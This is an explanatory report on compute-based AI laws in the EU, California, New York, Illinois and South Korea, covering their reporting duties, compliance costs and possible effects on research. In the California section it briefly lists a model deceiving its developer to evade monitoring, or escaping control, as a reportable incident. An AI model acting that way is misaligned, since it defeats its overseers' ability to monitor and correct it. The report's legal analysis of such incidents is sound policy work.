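# Are reporting duties triggered by training compute heavy enough to change AI research?

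## What is a compute threshold, and why might it change research?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California, New York and Illinois set it at 10^26. The duties range from notifying a regulator to hiring an outside auditor, and a developer whose model stays under the threshold avoits most of them. This gives developers some reason to train smaller models or look for methods that need less computation. People disagree about whether that reason is strong enough to change what AI researchers work on. The answer depends largely on what the duties cost and what a developer gives up by staying under the threshold.

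### Training compute

To train a model, a developer feeds it large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as one addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of steps is the model's training compute. A chip's speed is measured separately, in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

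NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP and about ten thousand to reach 10^26. Developers reach these totals in months by running thousands of chips in parallel.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. That is about twice the European threshold. Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and was the first model that Epoch AI placed above the American threshold. The European Commission estimates that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros.

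These comparisons go out of date quickly because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in about 17 months. Extrapolating from earlier trends, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

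Lawmakers chose compute for mostly practical reasons. They worry about dangerous abilities, but nobody can test a model for these before it exists. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also tracks ability fairly well. Researchers have found that prediction errors fall in a regular way as compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies more or less automatically. Heim and Koessler grant that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so they would use it mainly as an initial filter to pick models for closer examination.

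### How the thresholds came about

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which also defined the models it covered by their compute. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement following a year later. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept the threshold. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 FLOP. California passed a lighter law, SB 53, in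 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose amended version dates from 27 March 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining frontier model* that this version copies both California's 10^26 threshold and its practice of singling out developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, notes that some obligations wait until 2028.

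### A ladder of duties

People who argue about "the thresholds" often have quite different duties in mind, so it helps to rank those duties from lightest to heaviest.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell a government that a model is over the line or soon will be | The 2023 US order; the EU AI Act |
| Disclose | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | California, New York, Illinois |
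| Evaluate and mitigate | Test the model for serious risks, reduce them and secure the model | The EU AI Act |
| Submit to outside audit | Hire an independent party to check compliance | Illinois |
| Obtain prior approval | Wait for an authority or auditor to agree before training or release | None of these laws |

Notifying and disclosing are notification-level duties. The developer has to tell a government or the public something, but doesn't need permission to go ahead. The boundary is not entirely clear, because a company that must publish a safety plan must first write one, which can take real work. Still, the result of that work is a document, and the developer remains free to train and release.

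The EU's rules for its most capable models, known as systemic-risk duties, go beyond this level. They begin with a notification, but the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists risk assessment and mitigation, and the Act adds model evaluations and cybersecurity. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. This falls short of prior approval, because developers do not have to wait for the Commission's consent. Illinois has also gone beyond notification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make large developers pay for an independent audit every year.

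In California and New York, a compute threshold obliges a company to do little more than fill in some forms. The EU requires more than that, and Illinois will too once the audits begin.

### Getting more from less compute

The worry about research concerns a few techniques. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training run, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text or other data. Post-training comes next and can include fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller model picks up much of the larger one's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance, and it improves as researchers find better methods.

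Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that better algorithms have also had the same effect on language models as doubling their training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a model trained on 10^25 FLOP with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixteenth as much.

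Much then depends on which operations the law counts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to re-measure it each time. But the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Moving operations from pre-training to post-training therefore doesn't help a developer stay below the threshold. The techniques matter to this question only to the extent that they produce the same ability with fewer total operations.

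### The dispute

Michelle Lopes Maldonado sets out much of the critics' case in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from August 2026. Maldonado argues that increasingly efficient training lets developers reach a given capability with far less compute, and that distillation lets them derive a strong small model from a large one. Two equally capable models may then fall under different rules, while developers of harmless models above the threshold face a "compliance tax". New York's legislators at first wrote their law to cover distilled models, but the 2026 amendments removed that language.

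This is only a complaint about misclassification. The claim that thresholds steer research also assumes that if two routes lead to the same capability and only one carries duties, developers will put more effort into the one without duties. This reasoning holds wherever legislators set the threshold. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 changes which developers have this incentive but doesn't remove it.

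Defenders of compute thresholds have two replies. Heim and Koessler argue that, with any given method, less compute makes a weaker model, so a developer who cuts compute to avoid the duties also gives up some of the capability that justified them. They regard gradual efficiency gains as ordinary progress, not circumvention. Defenders also argue that the burden is small, and that a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to redesign its research programme to avoid a notification.

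Compute is expensive whether or not a law counts it, which complicates the critics' argument. If distillation or a better algorithm produced the same model for a tenth of the compute, developers would adopt it to save money, and the legal duty would add little to their reasons. A duty can change their choice only when the method that uses less compute gives a somewhat worse result than the large run, but the loss is smaller than the burden of complying. Few projects are likely to meet that condition if developers only have to notify a regulator, but many might if they need prior approval, which could hold up a release for months. Both camps could therefore be right, but about duties of different strictness.

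### What would count as a change of research

Developers might respond to a threshold in three ways, and arguments about avoidance tend to run them together.

A developer may trim one training run. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, then cuts it by a tenth. Its model comes out slightly weaker, and its researchers carry on as before. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a cut of a tenth equals about three and a half weeks of growth. Outsiders would struggle to detect the cut. When developers publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

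A developer may instead change where or when it releases a model, for example by launching in the United States first and in Europe months later or never. This can matter a good deal to European customers and to the developer's sales. But it is a product decision made after training, so the same model exists either way.

In a deeper response, the duties lead a laboratory to move staff, money and computing time out of large pre-training runs and into distillation, post-training or algorithmic efficiency. Only this response changes the direction of research. It is also the hardest to establish, because laboratories have many other reasons to economise. According to Epoch AI, for example, frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold every year. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training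 on a smaller model, but someone who saw only the compute totals could easily have mistaken it for avoidance of the duties. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably reverse it.

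## What must a developer do once a model crosses the line?

None of the laws now in force requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The laws differ in how much work they require, how early that work is due and what a developer risks by not doing it.

### The federal reporting duty

The oldest and lightest set of reporting duties is no longer in force. Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Each company had to describe its current and planned training, say who held the model's weights (its parameters) and how it protected them, and hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous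 behaviour.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also covered owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, plus seven days for any follow-up. After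 its first filing, a company with nothing to report would still have to confirm that each quarter, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row. The training run could go ahead regardless of the company's answers. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industry for national defence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of failure to comply* lets the bureau subpoena a company that doesn't respond, then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives.

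President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the federal trade regulations, but in mid-2026 that part still ended at 702.6 on eCFR. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a new category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's oversight as voluntary, with no licensing or preclearance. Binding compute thresholds in the United States are therefore left to the states.

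### California

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply to this group.

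A frontier developer below the revenue limit has few duties. By the day it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers commonly publish most of this in a model card, a document describing a new model, and the law accepts a model card as compliance. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who warn of dangers.

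The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

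A large frontier developer must also write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it secures unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments for each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

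The law requires the framework to describe the company's approach to each topic but lets the company decide which tests to run and how much risk to accept. Once the company publishes the framework, failing to follow it is a violation. This gives a cautious company some reason to promise less, although its weaker promises would be public.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still report, but it faces no civil penalty if it doesn't, though employees can sue over retaliation.

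Legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and a requirement to publish risk assessments of models in internal use. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee called the narrowed bill "very light-touch".

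Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

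### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

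The original RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead. A developer could avoid a limit on compute spending by finding a cheaper way to train, but that would not lower its revenue.

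Most of the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law almost word for word. It differs in giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, and in requiring the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail". The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

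New York's law also comes closest of any of these to setting a condition on training. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but nothing about the model. The act makes no provision for the regulator to reject a complete statement, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change.

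These duties could grow without another vote by the legislature. The scheme is run by an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so a developer planning a model for 2028 can't be sure today's list of duties will still be complete.

Illinois imposes much the same duties and adds an independent audit, a requirement that California's legislators had dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay fees from 1 January 2027, and renew the statement every year. The framework becomes compulsory on 1 January 2028. From that date, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, a developer must also hire an independent auditor every year.

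The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to experts in frontier model safety. It sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, where the developer departed from them, and how well the developer's internal controls work. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

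The auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would do. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe. A release doesn't depend on the audit's result, so a developer can release a model in March and have its audit in November. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as for other violations, and those penalties match New York's.

Companies can reuse much of their work across the three states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California and New York would let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal scheme, if their agencies approve one. Illinois extends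 this option to its whole act, but only if the federal scheme also requires audits.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets a compute line. Article 32 leaves the figure to a presidential decree, which puts it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under the decree, whether a system is covered also depends on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's safety and rights.

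The operator of such a system has to identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. On paper, these duties go further than California's, because the operator has to reduce risks as well as describe its approach to them. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and an operator can be fined for a safety failure only after ignoring an order to correct it. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

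### The European Union

The EU's duties are the heaviest, and they can begin before the model is trained. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market, is expected to estimate its training compute before the large pre-training run starts. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the provider can either multiply the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of their capacity it uses, or calculate the compute from the model's design. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

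Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the European threshold. If the provider plans another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold.

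Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the threshold or when the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. Since providers book their chips well in advance, they may have to notify the Commission months before training ends.

The provider can contest the classification in the same notification. It has to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, despite exceeding the threshold. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and doesn't suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. A provider can't rely on a successful challenge when it plans a training run, but it doesn't have to stop training while it waits.

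The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. A provider that objects can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. None of the three American states has kept a comparable power. Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold still have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these lighter duties, unless their model counts as a systemic risk.

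Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks it could create in the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice turns these broad instructions into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. A signatory must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must settle its safety framework within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release. It must also send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator,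 a report on the model by release day, though it can take up to 15 more working days if it has good reason and sends an interim report first.

The Code also goes further than the American laws on testing and incidents. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is two days.

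A signatory commits to decide in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if its own assessment finds that the model is within that limit. If the model exceeds the limit, the company has to add safeguards and assess it again. The company makes this decision itself rather than seeking prior approval, but a strict framework could delay a release by weeks. In California, a company faces a similar constraint only if it writes one into its own framework.

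The enforcement powers the Commission gained in August 2026 also let it demand documents and order a provider to reduce a risk. Providers that had a model on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which is hundreds of times what an American state could fine it for a single violation.

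### Which operations count?

The federal order gave little guidance on which operations to count. It referred to the compute used to train a model, and the 2024 proposal referred to a single "training run", but neither said whether to add later fine-tuning. The proposal did specify that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

New York and Illinois use California's rule, which counts the computing power used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "material modifications" by the developer. But a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definitions refer to the computing power the company itself uses.

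The three statutes don't mention distillation or synthetic data. On a plain reading, only the operations in a small model's own training count, so it stays below 10^26 even if it learned from a large model that was far above it. A laboratory that trained the large model itself is already a frontier developer because of that run. If its revenue is over $500 million, it still needs a framework and has to submit summaries of its internal risk assessments, even if it never releases the large model. It avoids only the transparency report for the small one. A company that distils a model bought from or published by somebody else avoids all the duties, provided it trains no frontier model of its own.

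The EU's rule is wider because the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, count all compute meant to improve the model before release, so generating synthetic data counts too. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. If a large model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training data, it uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on those tokens adds only about 1.8 × 10^23. The data accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total, which is still well below the threshold. The recitals don't mention the compute used to train the large model, which would usually be by far the largest item.

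The European Commission's guidelines also count a provider's later upgrades towards a model's total compute, because they treat everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. Another company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes over the provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

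| Law | Who it covers | Main filings | What counts towards the threshold | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule | Companies training above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological sequence models) | Quarterly notice of planned runs; answers within 30 days | Training operations; nothing explicit on later fine-tuning | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Order revoked in January 2025; rule never adopted |
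| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26; most duties only with revenue over $500 million | Framework; report by release day; incidents within 15 days | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same tests as California | As California, plus disclosure statement; incidents within 72 hours | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |
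| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Same tests as California | As New York, plus annual independent audit | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Systems at 10^26 that also meet tests of sophistication and impact | Results of risk management, to the ministry | Cumulative training compute | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026; grace period on fines |
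| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25, and smaller ones the Commission designates | Notification within two weeks; for Code signatories, framework before release and model report at release | All training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |

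## How much do these duties cost?

The most detailed public estimate suggests that strict European rules would cost a developer about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, less than half a percent of its investment in the model. Estimates for the American reporting duties are mostly lower. But these figures cover only staff time and fees, and a developer may care more about a leaked training plan or a late launch.

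### The Future Society's estimate

The €1 million figure comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, published in December 2023 as the EU was finishing negotiations over the AI Act. Its researchers estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which they considered the strictest proposal still under consideration. They used public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and the cost of similar checks on products such as cars and medical devices.

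The largest cost is the developer's own evaluation of its model. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, The Future Society assumed that the developer would add five full-time staff for three months. Three would be operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on about €425,000, the highest salary it found advertised for such a job. It also assumed that each tenfold increase in compute makes the evaluation a third longer, so at 10^25 FLOP the evaluation would take four months and cost €483,000.

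An outside evaluator then checks the model. Its experts work ten days a month at $3,000 a day, it charges €30,000 in fixed fees, and the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees at the developer support the work. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the evaluation takes a month and costs about €92,000. The researchers assumed that half of these models would fail and need a second evaluation, which raises the expected cost to €138,000. For models trained with 10^26 FLOP, they assumed a three-month evaluation and a 90% failure rate.

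The last item is technical documentation and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for making sure a product meets the rules. The Future Society took its €360,000 figure from the European Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems and applied it at every level of compute.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
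| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment (as published) | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

At 10^25 FLOP, the three items add up to €981,000, or 0.42% of the €234 million investment. That investment consists of €135 million for chips, €58 million for other hardware, €41 million for a year's staff costs and a little under €1 million for energy.

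The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, which never became law, rather than the cost of what the EU requires today. It called its figure an upper bound because the rival proposals were weaker. But the figure covers only evaluation and paperwork, while the final Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. A company with weak security could easily spend more than €1 million on that protection alone.

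The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society assumed that a developer buys its chips and counted their full price toward one model, even though the developer could reuse them. It argued that the most advanced developers often have to buy chips because cloud providers don't have large enough clusters to rent out. A developer that can rent would spend much less. If it paid €30 million to rent chips, in line with the Commission's estimate of tens of millions, and the same €41 million for staff, its total would be €71 million. The €981,000 would be 1.4% of that, more than three times the published share.

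The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used its results to argue for them, recommending binding requirements even at 10^24 FLOP. Still, several of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and frequent failed evaluations, raise its cost estimate. Even if the internal evaluation at 10^25 FLOP took 50 people instead of five, the total would rise to only €5.3 million, or 2.3% of the €234 million investment.

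Companies' decisions about the EU's Code of Practice offer some indirect evidence about the cost of the rules that did become law. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers signed it, according to New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), a statement by the two sponsors of New York's law, who took this as proof that such rules are workable. The signatures probably mean that these companies preferred the Code to demonstrating compliance some other way, and that they considered the European market worth the effort of complying. But they would have had to comply with the Act whether they signed or not, so their signatures don't show whether the Code costs them €1 million or €20 million.

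### Estimates for the American laws

The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 reporting rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Its notice in the Federal Register gives no breakdown. If 15 companies had to report, the most the department thought possible, each would spend an average of 333 hours, or about two months of one person's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $67,000 a year. With five companies, the same total would come to 1,000 hours and $200,000 each.

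The department didn't analyse the cost to small businesses, because it expected the rule to affect only "well-resourced technology companies". For most businesses of the relevant kind, "small" meant annual revenue of at most $47 million, and few companies of that size could pay for a training run above 10^26 operations.

In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), the trade group CCIA wrote that the estimate of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially if companies had to report every quarter. CCIA represents large technology companies, so it has better information about the work but also a reason to exaggerate it. It didn't offer an alternative figure. If the true number were ten times the estimate, each company would spend about $670,000 a year, or roughly 0.03% of the €2 billion that The Future Society expected a developer to invest in a model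 at 10^26 FLOP.

CCIA's suggested changes help show where the work would come from. It asked the department to require reports once or twice a year, allow 60 days for answers instead of 30, and let a company simply confirm that a model it had already reported was still in operation. It also wanted a list of activities that didn't count as training, since companies would otherwise have to work out what to report.

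*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute and opposed the bill, asked several leading language models to read it and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000.

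This is weak evidence, because the language models based their estimates on the text of the bill, without records of what companies actually spend. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the costs were unpredictable, but it may also reflect how little information the models had. The bill was also more demanding than the law New York eventually adopted. Rinehart says it required regular outside audits and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. Even so, the highest estimate is only about one and a half years of work for one employee.

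California's legislators had several fiscal analyses of SB 53, but these estimated only the state's costs, not the developers'. The last of them, California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the Office of Emergency Services would spend perhaps a few million dollars a year on receiving and reviewing reports. An analysis of an earlier version of the bill, Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), put the Justice Department's costs at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff. These figures can't stand in for the developers' costs, because a government office can spend much longer on a report than the company spent writing it.

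In New York, however, large developers must pay for the state office that administers the law. The New York State Senate's text requires them to pay in proportion but doesn't specify in proportion to what. If the office cost $3 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $300,000, more than four times the $67,000 implied by the Commerce Department's estimate for a year of federal reporting.

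### What companies already do

A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities would pay for those tests with or without the law. Only the added cost, meaning what the company spends because of the law, could change its plans.

For the largest developers, California's SB 53 may add little cost. Anthropic supported the law and told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in a letter that it and many other frontier companies already followed the required practices. It listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. New York's legislators similarly wrote into their state's law that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice, though they complained that some developers gave too little information.

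Anthropic may have had other reasons to say this. A company that already does the work loses little when a law requires it, and gains if its competitors have to catch up. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using regulation to hurt smaller firms. But Anthropic's claim is easy to check because the frameworks and model reports it referred to are public.

A company with a good framework still has some new work to do, though none of it requires a new research team. It needs lawyers to check what it publishes, staff to prepare regular summaries for the state, and a process for deciding quickly whether an incident is reportable. Large developers in California must also let safety employees report concerns anonymously and send them monthly updates on the investigation.

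The Future Society's figures already exclude most existing safety work. Its five evaluators are in addition to the testers it assumed every affected company already employed. Subtracting existing safety work from its €981,000 figure would therefore deduct most of that work twice.

The added cost can also grow even if the law stays the same. Anthropic warned that, without a law, competition could give companies growing reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If a company would otherwise have halved its testing budget in 2028, a law that makes it keep its promises costs it the money it would have saved. Without the law, the company could drop these duties when they became inconvenient. If it has to follow its published framework, it must at least announce and justify the change.

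The argument from existing practice is much weaker for a company building its first frontier model, which may have no safety team or framework. How much it has to set up depends on where it operates and how large it is. California requires little of a startup until its annual revenue passes $500 million, and by then it can afford a few more staff.

A large company from another industry gets no such grace period. If a bank or carmaker with billions in revenue trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, all of California's duties would apply immediately. The experts who advised California's governor warned that revenue thresholds might apply to established companies that were only experimenting with AI. Such a company would bear the gross cost, since it would already be doing little of the required work, but it could easily afford it.

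The European rules are hardest on a small newcomer, because the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies regardless of revenue. Suppose a startup has to hire 20 people for a year to evaluate its model and run its safety programme. At the average salary in The Future Society's team, about €290,000, they would cost €5.8 million. External evaluation and documentation would bring the total to €6.3 million, which is about 9% of the budget if the startup rents its chips and spends €71 million on the model. The team of 20 is only a guess, and a startup could save some of this by adapting the frameworks that larger companies have published. But a cost of around 9% could affect what the startup decides to train, whereas 0.42% probably wouldn't.

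### Costs that don't appear on the payroll

Under reporting rules, companies must give the government information that their competitors would want. The Commerce Department called the training plans and security details it wanted "extremely sensitive", but proposed to receive companies' notifications by email. The law the department relied on prohibits it from disclosing such information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. CCIA still asked for a safer way to submit the information, limits on how much the government collects, and an explicit exemption from public-records requests.

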